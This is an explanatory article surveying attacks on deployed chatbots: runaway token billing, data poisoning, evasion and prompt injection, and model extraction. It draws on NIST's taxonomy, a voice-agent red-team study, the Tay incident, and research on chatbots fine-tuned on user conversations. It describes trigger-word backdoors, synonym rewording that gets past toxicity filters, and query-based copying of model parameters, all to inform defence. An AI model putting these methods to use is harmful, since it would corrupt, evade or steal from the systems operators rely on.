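# Attacks on deployed chatbots and virtual assistants: spam traffic, model extraction, data poisoning and evasion

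## How a virtual agent works and where it can be attacked

A virtual agent is a chatbot or voice assistant that an organisation deploys to answer questions or carry out tasks for its customers or staff. Banks use them to report balances, shops to handle returns, and employers to reset forgotten passwords. The technology dates from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that matched typed sentences against patterns and turned them into questions. *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space* (Qammar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces chatbots from ELIZA through Siri and Alexa to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

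The operator is the organisation that deploys an agent and pays for its use. It usually buys access to the underlying model from a provider, the company that runs the model. Hostile users can harm both. They can send traffic that runs up the operator's bill. They can extract the model, or text it memorised in training, by collecting its answers. They can poison the data that the agent learns from or consults. They can also word a message so that the agent breaks its own rules, which researchers call evasion. All of these attacks can come through the same chat window that ordinary customers use.

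### One message through two designs

Suppose a bank customer types a message asking for her checking account balance. In the older design, the message goes to an intent classifier, a model that assigns each message to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as "balance" or "lost card", and often attaches a confidence score. If the score is high, ordinary program code runs the script for that purpose, which asks for identification, looks up the account and puts the figure into a sentence that someone at the bank wrote in advance. If the score is low, the agent replies with some variant of "I'm not trained on that", as did the commercial systems studied in *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017). This narrow range of replies annoys customers, but it also protects the bank, because an attacker can trigger the wrong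 reply but can't make the agent write a new one.

In the newer design, a large language model (LLM) writes the replies. An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text and generates its reply one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Before each reply, the agent's software assembles one long input from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, any passages found by searching the operator's document collection (the retrieval store), and the results of any tools the agent has used.

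*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026), a security test of voice agents, includes the system prompt of a mock bank agent. The prompt lists seven banking functions, among them an identity check, a balance look-up and a money transfer, and requires the identity check before the others. When a customer asks for their balance, the model first generates a request for a phone number and a security answer. Once it has them, it generates a call to the identity function. The bank's software runs the call and returns a temporary pass. The model then generates a call to the balance function with that pass. When the figure comes back, the model runs a fourth time to write the sentence that the customer hears.

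Many of the vulnerabilities of LLM applications arise because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy compares this weakness to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The system prompt, the customer's words and a paragraph from a retrieved web page all end up in one stretch of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows an instruction from someone who had no right to give it.

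### What happens after the reply

The software logs each conversation. In the two systems that Sandbank and colleagues examined, each log entry held a conversation number, a turn number, the customer's input and the agent's response. The customer may add a rating. Staff read a sample of the logs, usually the worst ones, and look for gaps in the training data or faults in the scripts. With an intent classifier, they often fix problems by labelling the misunderstood messages correctly, adding them to the training set and training the classifier again. Some of the training data therefore comes from messages written by strangers.

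LLM-based agents have more such return paths. The operator may rewrite the system prompt, correct a document in the retrieval store, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on selected conversations. The provider may use conversations and ratings to train later models if its terms allow. Some agents also have a memory, which saves notes from one conversation and loads them into the next without retraining. The delay between a stranger's message and a change in the agent's behaviour ranges from seconds for memory to months for a new model. Any human review happens during that delay. Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 Twitter chatbot, updated itself from users' messages in real time, which left almost no time for review.

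### Who pays whom

Customers normally chat for free, and the operator pays. Under per-token billing it pays the provider for every token that goes into the model and, typically at a higher price, for every token that comes out. The model retains nothing between runs, so the software sends the system prompt and the whole history again at each turn. Let the system prompt have *s* tokens, each customer message *u* and each reply *r*. A conversation of *n* turns then consumes

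*ns* + *u* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *r* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens and *nr* output tokens, if each turn takes one run. With invented but unremarkable values (*s* = 1,500, *u* = 50, *r* = 150), ten turns consume 24,500 input tokens and forty turns 218,000: nearly nine times as many for four times the turns. Retrieved documents and tool calls push the figure up. Discounts on repeated input, which many providers offer, and cutting off old history pull it down.

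Under per-conversation billing, the operator buys a finished agent from a software vendor and pays a fixed price for each conversation, or for each one the agent resolves. The vendor pays the provider by the token. The vendor therefore bears the extra cost of a very long conversation, while the operator's bill grows with the number of conversations, even if each is only one line long. If the contract charges only for resolved conversations, junk traffic may cost the operator nothing, unless the vendor counts a conversation as resolved when the user stops replying. The cheapest way to hurt an operator therefore depends on the contract, which the attacker has probably never seen.

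### Where the four attacks enter

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access needed | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic that runs up the bill | The operator's money spent | The chat window, or the interface behind it | Use |
| Extraction | A copy of the model, or text it memorised | Many questions and their answers | Use |
| Poisoning | Changed behaviour later on | A way to write into training data, ratings, memory or documents | Training, or any time before the conversation that suffers |
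| Evasion | A broken rule now | The chat window, or a text that the agent will read | Use |

Most of these attackers have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. The bill-raising attack is the easiest to carry out this way because the attacker doesn't need any particular answer, only long answers or many of them. It is usually called denial of wallet, to distinguish it from the older denial of service, because the agent keeps running while its operator pays more. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, classifies it as "unbounded consumption".

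Extraction requires more access. Vassilev and colleagues point out that query access varies in how far the user can control the generation and whether the system also returns probabilities for its words. A shop's chat window gives the least access and the provider's API gives more, so a serious attacker has a reason to become the provider's customer instead of going through the shop. An attacker who does use the shop's chatbot gets answers influenced by the shop's system prompt, and his queries raise the shop's token bill whether he intends it or not.

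Poisoning is the only one of the four attacks for which the return paths matter more than the reply. A message that has no immediate effect can still do damage later if it ends up in a training set. An operator can close most of an outsider's routes by not training the agent on its logs, keeping no memory and writing all its own documents, but the agent then does not improve, and it still inherits whatever the provider's training data contained.

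The division omits some combinations and reflects a judgment about others. Oras (2025) reviewed twelve papers for a bachelor's thesis, *Threat-Based Analysis and Management of Security Risks in AI Chatbot Systems*, and identified data poisoning, prompt injection and model extraction as the most critical threats. Attacks that run up the operator's bill are not on that list, and they do not quite fit NIST's taxonomy either.

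### How NIST divides the same ground

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems they name four goals. An availability attack disrupts other users' access. An integrity attack makes the system work against its own purpose and serve the attacker's. A privacy attack obtains restricted information. "Misuse enablement" gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. They also name four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of resources that the model will read, and control of the model itself. These capabilities apply well to virtual agents, and the access column above largely follows them.

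The goals apply less well. Raising the operator's bill, as a denial-of-wallet attack does, fits none of them, because their definition of availability is about whether other people can use the system, and during such an attack other people still can. The closest attack they list is the energy-latency attack, which makes a model use far more computation and energy than normal, but the harm they describe is a slow or unusable service.

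Their privacy goal, however, is too broad. It covers a competitor who reconstructs a provider's model, a stranger who recovers somebody's phone number from the training data, and a user who gets the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. They acknowledge that traditional security would call this confidentiality. For an operator, these cases differ in who is harmed and who can sue. Their glossary also defines model extraction as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. An attacker who trains a copy on the model's answers needs neither, although the main text does discuss copies that only perform similarly.

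Vassilev and colleagues note that one technique can serve several goals. The index at the front of their report (NIST reported an error on one of its pages in June 2025) lists prompt injection under all four goals. An operator who knows that an attack was a prompt injection therefore knows how it worked but not what the attacker was trying to achieve.

Poisoned documents are the hardest case to classify. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference during training, so they treat a false document planted in a retrieval store as indirect prompt injection, even though the technique they describe under that heading is called "knowledge base poisoning". The table above groups it with poisoning because of what the operator has to guard, which is a store of text that outlasts the conversation. The drawback is that the planted document often works by containing an instruction, which makes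 the same incident poisoning by location and evasion by mechanism. I don't expect any scheme to remove that overlap while data and instructions share a channel. Vassilev and colleagues mention ratings and memory, which an agent's own users can write to, only in passing.

### The attacks tried out on voice agents

Li and colleagues tested a similar range of attacks on agents that take speech directly. They built mock agents for a bank call centre, an IT support desk and a logistics dispatcher, and ran them on seven OpenAI, Google and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. An automated attacker based on GPT-4o held conversations of up to ten turns with the agents, using five personas such as an impatient customer or a supposed insider. They then used a language model to classify, from each transcript, whether the agent had complied.

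Their five scenarios do not match the four classes one to one, and nobody in the test tried to copy a model. Authentication bypass (passing as someone else) and privilege escalation (obtaining powers the caller should not have) count as evasion here. So does privacy leakage, because the leaked data are customer records in the bank's database, not text from the model's training data. "Data poisoning" means false entries in the conversation history or the operator's records. "Resource abuse" covers floods of pointless requests, but they report the share of interactions that were off-topic, which does not directly measure cost.

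| Scenario | Agent reads raw records | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Privacy leakage | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Data poisoning | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Resource abuse | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The ranges run from the most to the least resistant model. A query layer between the agent and the database stopped the first two attacks on every model, presumably because an agent cannot reveal a record that never enters its input. The layer did little to reduce off-topic use, and the poisoning rate rose for all five OpenAI and Google models.

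The exact percentages should be read with some caution. The design allows 50 attempts per scenario and model, but no count out of 50 gives GPT-4o's bypass rate of 10.4%, so the figures must involve some further averaging. The text also gives a maximum of 20.8% for authentication bypass, while the highest rate in the results table is 18.0%. In addition, the bank agent's system prompt forbids it to refuse help or send customers elsewhere, which may well have made it more compliant than a careful operator's agent would be. The difference between the two database designs is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the ranking of the models may not hold.

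### Bad conversations without an attacker

Most conversations that go wrong involve no attack. NIST's taxonomy does not cover these ordinary failures, but operators have to consider them when reading logs, because a customer who repeats herself five times and a script that probes for a weakness can leave similar traces.

Sandbank and colleagues, at IBM, studied the worst of these conversations, which they called egregious. They drew 10,000 conversations at random from each of two companies' agents, one supporting online sales and the other software products. Four experts labeled a sample of 1,100 from the first company and 200 from the second, marking a conversation as egregious if it was so bad that they would want a human to step in. At least three of the four experts marked 95 conversations at the first company (8.6%) and 16 at the second (8%) as egregious.

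Their detector used 16 features. Two measured how similar the agent's successive replies were and how often it gave the "not trained" reply. Eight concerned the customer, including rephrasing, negative emotion and requests for a human. The other six covered the exchange between them, such as an angry message that got a "not trained" reply, or the length of the conversation. A standard linear classifier combined all 16 features.

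On the first company's data, the model found 79% of the egregious conversations, and 47% of the conversations it flagged were egregious. A model that used only the words of the conversation found 56%, with nearly the same precision. The difference grew when the researchers trained both models on the first company's data and tested them on the second's. The model with behavioural features still found 81%, while the words-only model found 6%. That test had only 16 egregious conversations, of which the model with behavioural features found 13, so the result is encouraging but tentative.

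None of this detects hostility. Sandbank and colleagues mention malicious users as one extreme cause of bad conversations, but they did not ask the judges whether a user meant harm, and some of the features indicate faults in the agent itself. They estimate that 48% of customers' rephrasings came after the agent misread the customer's intent, in egregious and ordinary conversations alike. An operator could tolerate false alarms when using such a detector to call in a human agent, but using it to block users would cut off many customers whom the virtual agent had already failed. The detector would also miss someone trying to copy the model, who asks clear questions, gets good answers and has no reason to get angry.

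## Poisoning chatbots that learn from their users, 2016 to 2023

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone could talk to it by mentioning its account in a tweet. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust, before Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after its release. Researchers who build chatbots that learn from their users still cite Tay as a warning.

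Microsoft built Tay from anonymised and filtered public data and from material written by its staff, including improvisational comedians. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft would also record Tay's conversations to tailor the bot's speech to individual people.

Users soon found that they could easily misuse Tay by telling it to "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one user doing this successfully after first failing to get an antisemitic remark out of the bot. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and caption it, so people sent it pictures of Hitler. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Tay did have some filters for vulgarity, according to sources at Microsoft.

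The day after Tay's launch, Fortune (2016) printed Microsoft's first explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft apologized on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blaming a coordinated attack by a "subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, it accidentally put the bot back online during testing and had to remove it again.

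### Did Tay learn from the attack?

The public evidence that Tay retrained itself on hostile tweets as they came in is weaker than the usual account suggests. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) repeat that account in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, although they concede that the incident yielded little technical information. The tweets prove that Tay copied text on command, but this is closer to evasion than to poisoning because copying requires no learning. The bot repeats the text within one exchange, and the next user may see no effect.

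Microsoft's website for Tay said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets ...", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. That could describe a private file of notes on each user or a shared model that changed by the hour. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues for a third possibility, that the "repeat after me" game was a hand-written rule left over from an open-source chatbot library. On that view, Tay's main fault was poor testing. Microsoft has not made public whether the game was a built-in command.

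The best evidence that Tay really learned from users is the tweets that nobody dictated. A report carried by Zeus News concluded that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but it also described an otherwise dull conversation in which Tay answered a question about a comedian's atheism with a remark about Hitler. Tay could have picked that up from other users the same day, or equally from the public data, which was text from the internet. Finding out which would require Microsoft's logs, to compare Tay's answers before and after the hostile messages for users who had sent none of them.

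### How planted messages move a classifier

Whatever happened inside Tay, the mechanism people attribute to it is real, and a simple intent classifier can illustrate it. Suppose a bank's classifier reduces each message to a single number. Messages about balances scatter around 0 and messages about lost cards around 10. The classifier assigns each new message to the class with the nearer mean, so the boundary is at 5. The bank periodically recomputes both means from its logs.

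Let the "balance" class hold *n* genuine messages with mean μ, and let an attacker add *m* messages that all sit at *a*. The new mean is

μ' = (*n*μ + *ma*)/(*n* + *m*)

With 900 genuine messages at a mean of 0 and 100 planted ones at 9, the mean rises to 0.9. The boundary, halfway between the mean and 10, moves from 5 to 5.45, so lost-card messages that score between 5 and 5.45 now get the balance script. If genuine lost-card messages follow a bell curve around 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the share that gets the wrong script rises from 2.3% to 3.4%.

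That is a modest effect for a tenth of the class's data. The boundary moves half as far as the mean, and the mean's shift depends on the share of planted messages and how far away they lie. Moving the boundary to 6 would take 257 planted messages at the same distance, or 22% of the class.

The example also assumes that the 100 messages enter the training set under the wrong label. The current classifier would label a message at 9 as a lost card, so the attack works as described only if the attacker can influence the labels, for example through a button that lets users confirm or correct the agent's guess.

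If the classifier labels its own logs, the attacker needs two rounds of 100 messages to do what 100 mislabelled ones did in one. He first sends 100 messages at 4.9, just on the "balance" side of the boundary, which move the mean to 0.49 and the boundary to 5.245. After that retraining, another 100 messages at 5.2 also count as "balance", and if the bank keeps its old data, they move the boundary to 5.46. Real classifiers work with hundreds of numbers per message and usually fit weights instead of comparing averages, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size.

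Spam can do the same damage unintentionally, because the formula doesn't depend on the sender's intent. Advertisements or pasted song lyrics will move the mean if they fall mostly on one side of it and are filed under "balance". A hundred such messages spread evenly between 0 and 10 average 5, which moves the boundary to 5.25, more than half as far as the deliberate attack moved it. Spam that falls equally on both sides of the mean doesn't move it, but still wastes the time of whoever labels the logs.

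The closest measurement is of careless labels rather than stray messages. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When half of the users were "lazy trolls", who labelled 80% of their messages at random, the error rate rose from 4% to 16%. When the same number of users deliberately gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Careless users did roughly half the damage of malicious ones because a random choice between two labels is right half the time. However, half is a very large share of users to be careless, and an intent classifier with dozens of classes may react differently.

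### Teaching a chatbot to be abusive

A chatbot that writes its own sentences can learn new things to say from its users. Weeks and colleagues tested this on chatbots that developers periodically fine-tune on recent conversations, a practice they call dialog-based learning. The developers train only on the users' messages, because training on the bot's own replies would reinforce its mistakes. Each training example pairs a user's message with the three turns before it, and the model learns to produce that message as the reply. An attacker who controls only one side of a conversation can therefore write the messages that the bot learns to imitate.

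The researchers used two small models. They built one, DD-BART (140 million parameters), from a public language model and a set of everyday dialogues. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality. Other chatbots stood in for honest users, since using people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. For each model, the researchers generated 24,000 conversations of ten turns and trained five copies on random halves of the resulting examples.

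The researchers defined the injection rate as the share of conversations in which the attacker placed at least one abusive message, and varied it from 1% to 40%. In the always-toxic variant, all of the attacker's turns in those conversations were abusive. The attacker was always a program, which took its abuse from a collection of tweets, a chatbot the researchers had trained on abusive Reddit comments, or a general-purpose language model they had prompted to be rude. The trained chatbot was the most effective source in most settings, probably because its insults fitted the conversation. The table gives the share of abusive replies after an attack using that chatbot.

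| Poisoned conversations | DD-BART, polite input | DD-BART, abusive input | BlenderBot, polite input | BlenderBot, abusive input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |

Polite users get few abusive replies until the attacker conducts a tenth of all conversations. A few accounts could reach that share on a little-used chatbot but would struggle to on a busy one. Abusive users start to get abusive replies when the attacker's share is 1%. The true rates of abusive replies are probably somewhat higher, because the classifier that counted them missed about a third of the abusive messages in its own test.

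In the triggered variant, often called a backdoor, the attacker sends a harmless message containing a chosen word, waits for the reply and then sends abuse, so that the model learns to associate the word with an abusive answer. At a 1% injection rate, this had almost no effect on DD-BART. At 10%, the model answered 74.82% of polite messages containing the word with abuse, but only 1.30% of polite messages without it. The same attack was much less effective on BlenderBot, which gave abusive answers to only 2.18% of polite messages containing the word, even at a 30% injection rate. When the researchers switched to a more repetitive attacker, that figure rose to 99.50%, compared with 0.58% for polite messages without the word. Repetition makes planted messages easier to find by looking for near-duplicates, but an operator who tested the poisoned bot with ordinary questions would see almost nothing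 wrong.

### Filters against an attacker who knows about them

The defences that Weeks and colleagues tested all rely on a classifier that recognises abusive text. An operator can use it to remove abusive examples before training, and can also filter the bot's replies with it. Alternatively, the operator can keep the abusive examples but label them as toxic, train the model with those labels, and ask it for a clean reply when it is in use. The researchers also tried Perspective API, a widely used moderation service, as a training filter.

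They compared an attacker who ignores the filter with an adaptive one who designs his messages to get past it. The adaptive attacker replaced words with synonyms until a publicly available toxicity classifier no longer flagged the messages, so he needed no access to the operator's own filter. The figures below are for DD-BART at a 30% injection rate. They show the share of abusive replies to abusive input for the always-toxic attack, and to messages with the trigger word for the triggered attack.

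| Defence | Always-toxic, ordinary | Always-toxic, adaptive | Triggered, ordinary | Triggered, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 89.62% | 61.56% |
| Filter on training data | 5.86% | 36.72% | 0.02% | 46.56% |
| Perspective API on training data | 10.86% | 31.00% | 0.72% | 38.70% |
| Filter on training data and replies | 5.42% | 18.24% | 0.00% | 13.38% |
| Marking examples as toxic or clean | 6.62% | 33.52% | 0.00% | 47.46% |

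The results against the ordinary attacker make the defence look better than it would be in practice. The researchers used the same classifier to choose the abusive comments for training the attacker's chatbot, to filter the attack and to measure the outcome. No real operator would have a filter that well matched to its attacker. When they trained a filter on insults alone, the share of abusive examples caught fell from 97% to 70% for DD-BART and from 96% to 60% for BlenderBot. Perspective API caught only 17.3% of the attack at its recommended threshold, so they lowered the threshold, which in a real deployment would presumably block more innocent messages.

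The adaptive triggered attack was far less effective against BlenderBot: at most 3.34% of its replies were abusive under any of the defences. Weeks and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the reworded messages fooled the defender's classifier in this case, and they expect a better rewording method to do more harm. The weakness of the attack may therefore explain the low rate as much as BlenderBot's own resistance does.

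*Optimus* (2025), a later defence against the same attack, also reports an injection rate, but the rate is based on poisoned message pairs instead of poisoned conversations, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. It also covers replies that merely agree with an abusive message, which a filter for abusive wording could easily miss.

### Discounting the trolls

Weeks and colleagues did not model accounts, so their defences assess each message without using information about its sender. A year earlier, researchers at Meta had tried taking the sender into account. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, partly to collect conversations for training later versions. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down. The developers expected some users to be hostile, and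 Ju and colleagues worked on how to learn from the rest.

Their method assumes that trolls are repeat offenders. They split the labelled messages into several parts and predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. They then compare each prediction with the label the user gave, and discard all messages from users who disagree with the predictions too often. From the remaining users they discard only the disputed messages, and they train the final classifier on what is left.

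To test this, they built a benchmark from messages with known true labels. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. Half the users were helpers, who always labelled correctly, and half were trolls. The table gives the final classifier's error rate for two kinds of troll. One usually flips the labels, and the other sends only subtly unsafe messages and marks them all as safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Trolls who flip labels | Trolls who mark unsafe messages safe |
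|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard disputed messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against label-flippers, the combined method removes most of the damage, but it lowers performance by one percentage point when there are no trolls. It is also wasteful, since only 54% of what it discarded in the label-flipper test was troll data. Against the second kind of troll, all three removal methods did worse than no defence. Ju and colleagues think this may be partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

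The failure in the last column is important because when developers train a bot on conversations, nobody labels the users' lines, and every line is treated as good by default. Ju and colleagues point out that real BlenderBot 3 conversations have this form. They therefore used an existing safety classifier to score 527 messages from those conversations. Averaging each user's scores again found more trolls than judging messages one at a time, but the method now relied on the classifier to recognize unsafe messages, so a troll who can fool it can again go undetected.

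The method also works only if the share of hostile users is low enough. Its predictions come from a model trained on the same contaminated labels, so most of those labels must be right. If half of the users flip 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are wrong. If such trolls made up 62.5% of users, half of the labels would be wrong, and at that level Ju and colleagues' undefended classifier did no better than chance. With more trolls than that, the method would presumably start to throw out the helpers. An attacker can also defeat the averaging by opening a new account for every message, because each account then has only one message.

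BlenderBot 3's real traffic was less hostile than the benchmark. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the bot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. By that measure, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial, and the paper puts the share of adversarial participants at about 30%. A much-publicised free demo probably attracts more people who want to break it than a bank's help page does.

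Feedback from honest users was also unreliable, so developers can't learn much from a thumbs down. When crowdworkers reviewed replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, they judged 46% of them to be good. The figure was almost the same in ordinary conversations (44%).

### Batches, reviewers and frozen models

Meta had already given up the kind of learning that people attributed to Tay. Shuster and colleagues state that BlenderBot 3 would learn in "successive large batches" and that "the model is not updated online". Batching gives the operator time to inspect the messages, and it dilutes a short burst of hostile ones. In the bank example, 100 planted messages among one day's 900 genuine ones moved the mean by 0.9. In a month's batch with 27,000 genuine messages, the same 100 move it by 0.03. Dilution doesn't help if the attacker keeps up the same share of messages all month.

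This approach makes a chatbot slower to learn. Tay's users expected it to change within hours, whereas the last of the conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed took place in November 2022 and their paper on the improved model, BlenderBot 3x, appeared in June 2023. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, against 85.3% for the old one. Learning from a partly hostile public can clearly work, but several changes in training contributed to the gain, and the figures do not show how much came from ignoring trolls.

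Human review makes the delay useful, but people can read only a small share of the data. To assess the quality of messages and feedback, three crowdworkers rated each of about 23,000 messages out of 5.2 million. Xu and colleagues then trained a model on such ratings and on the users' feedback, and used it to grade the rest. This is the usual compromise, but it again relies on a classifier that an adaptive attacker can try to fool. If 1% of conversations are poisoned, someone who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, which would be enough to raise the alarm but not to clean the data.

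An operator can also test each new version on a fixed set of questions before releasing it. This should catch a bot that has become generally abusive, but would probably miss one that misbehaves only in response to a trigger word, unless one of the questions contained that word.

The most cautious course is to freeze the model, so that nothing a customer types changes its parameters. This prevents customers' messages from shifting the decision boundary or training the model on abuse. But the agent keeps misunderstanding the same requests, and when the bank launches a new product, somebody has to write the training examples by hand, without the wording that real customers use. User input can also still return to the model through other paths, such as memory and retrieved documents. BlenderBot 3, for example, wrote notes on its users into a long-term memory while its parameters stayed fixed.

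## Copying a model through its public interface, 2016 to 2024

Freezing a model stops customers from changing it, but they can still copy it by sending inputs and recording the outputs. A frozen model is probably easier to copy than one that keeps changing. In parameter recovery, the attacker uses the outputs to work out the numbers inside the model. In imitation, the attacker trains another model to give the same answers, without learning the original's internals.

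Researchers judge a copy by what Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) call accuracy and fidelity in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Accuracy is how well the copy does the task, and fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the target, right or wrong. A copy can match the target's accuracy without matching all its outputs. When both get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, they agree on every question if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if they never make the same one. A competitor who wants a free substitute needs accuracy, while an attacker who wants to get a message past the target needs fidelity, especially on the target's mistakes.

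### Solving for the parameters

Parameter recovery can be very cheap, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Their simplest case is logistic regression, a common classifier for two classes. It describes each input by *d* numbers **x**, multiplies them by *d* weights **w**, adds a bias β, and turns the result into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β))

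Many services returned this probability as a confidence score. Anyone who sees it can undo the last step:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + β

The left side, the log-odds, is now known. The right side is linear in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries give enough equations to find them all, provided no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a bank's classifier estimates the probability that a message is about a lost card. Its two features record whether the message contains "stolen" and whether it contains "balance", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The attacker sends one message with neither word, one with only "stolen" and one with only "balance". The classifier returns probabilities of 62.2%, 92.4% and 37.8%, which are log-odds of about 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5.

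| Query | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | *w*₁ + β = 2.5 | *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | *w*₂ + β = −0.5 | *w*₂ = −1 |

He can now calculate that a message with both words has log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 82%, without sending it. Copying the classifier takes three queries whether the bank trained it on a thousand labelled messages or a million.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy logistic regressions trained on several public data sets. The copies matched the originals on every test input. On Amazon's machine-learning service, copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, but they used the same interface as any customer.

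A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits. It doesn't give equations of this kind, but its confidence scores still leak information because each end point tends to have its own score. The researchers used 1,150 queries to rebuild a tree with 26 end points hosted on another service, BigML. They did this by changing one feature at a time and watching the score.

### Rounding or hiding the scores

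Rounding gives little protection to a model this simple. If the bank's classifier reports 62%, 92% and 38%, the attacker calculates a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98, and his copy still puts all four possible messages in the right class. In tests on larger classifiers of the same family, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack without any scores. Rounding protected some of the decision trees better, because it gave different end points the same score.

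Hiding the scores altogether helps more. From the bank's labels alone, the attacker learns only that the first two messages are about lost cards and the third isn't, and infinitely many sets of weights fit those labels. He has to search for inputs where the label flips, and even a perfect search can't reveal the parameters' scale, because doubling all of them changes no label. A method that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published in 2005 needed about 2,050 queries on average for the models that had taken 41 with scores. Tramèr and colleagues used 827 queries to make copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs. They did this by repeatedly training a copy and querying the cases on which it was least certain.

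At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, making fifty times as many queries raised the bill only from less than a cent to about 20 cents. Neural networks took many more queries to copy, with or without scores. With scores, small networks with one hidden layer of 20 units took 5,410 queries on average to copy with over 99.9% agreement. Without scores, 108,200 queries gave about 99% agreement.

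Solving equations also requires the attacker to know the target's architecture, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the architecture and tested their guesses, which is feasible when a service offers only a few simple types of model. They did not try their attacks on models that take text. Soon afterwards, companies began to adopt language models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the attacks on these models mostly use imitation.

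### Imitating a fine-tuned language model

Google released the language model BERT to the public in 2018. A company can fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled examples to sort messages or find answers in a document. An attacker can download the same BERT, so he already has most of what the company started with. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this helps him copy the company's model.

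The researchers fine-tuned the target models themselves and assumed that the attacker had none of the training data. The attacker's queries were either random strings of words or text from Wikipedia. For tasks that compare two texts, the attacker made the second by changing words in the first or sampling words from it, so the questions were mostly nonsense. The attacker then fine-tuned a separate BERT model on the target's answers. The table shows the results for Wikipedia text. Its costs are based mostly on Google's prices for similar services.

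| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes-or-no question on a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

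(The scores for finding answers are F1 scores out of 100, which give partial credit for overlapping words.)

The sentiment classifier was the easiest to copy. Querying it with only random words produced a copy with 90.1% accuracy, and using a tenth of the Wikipedia queries produced one with 89.6%. The $5 copy of the yes-or-no model is much less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%.

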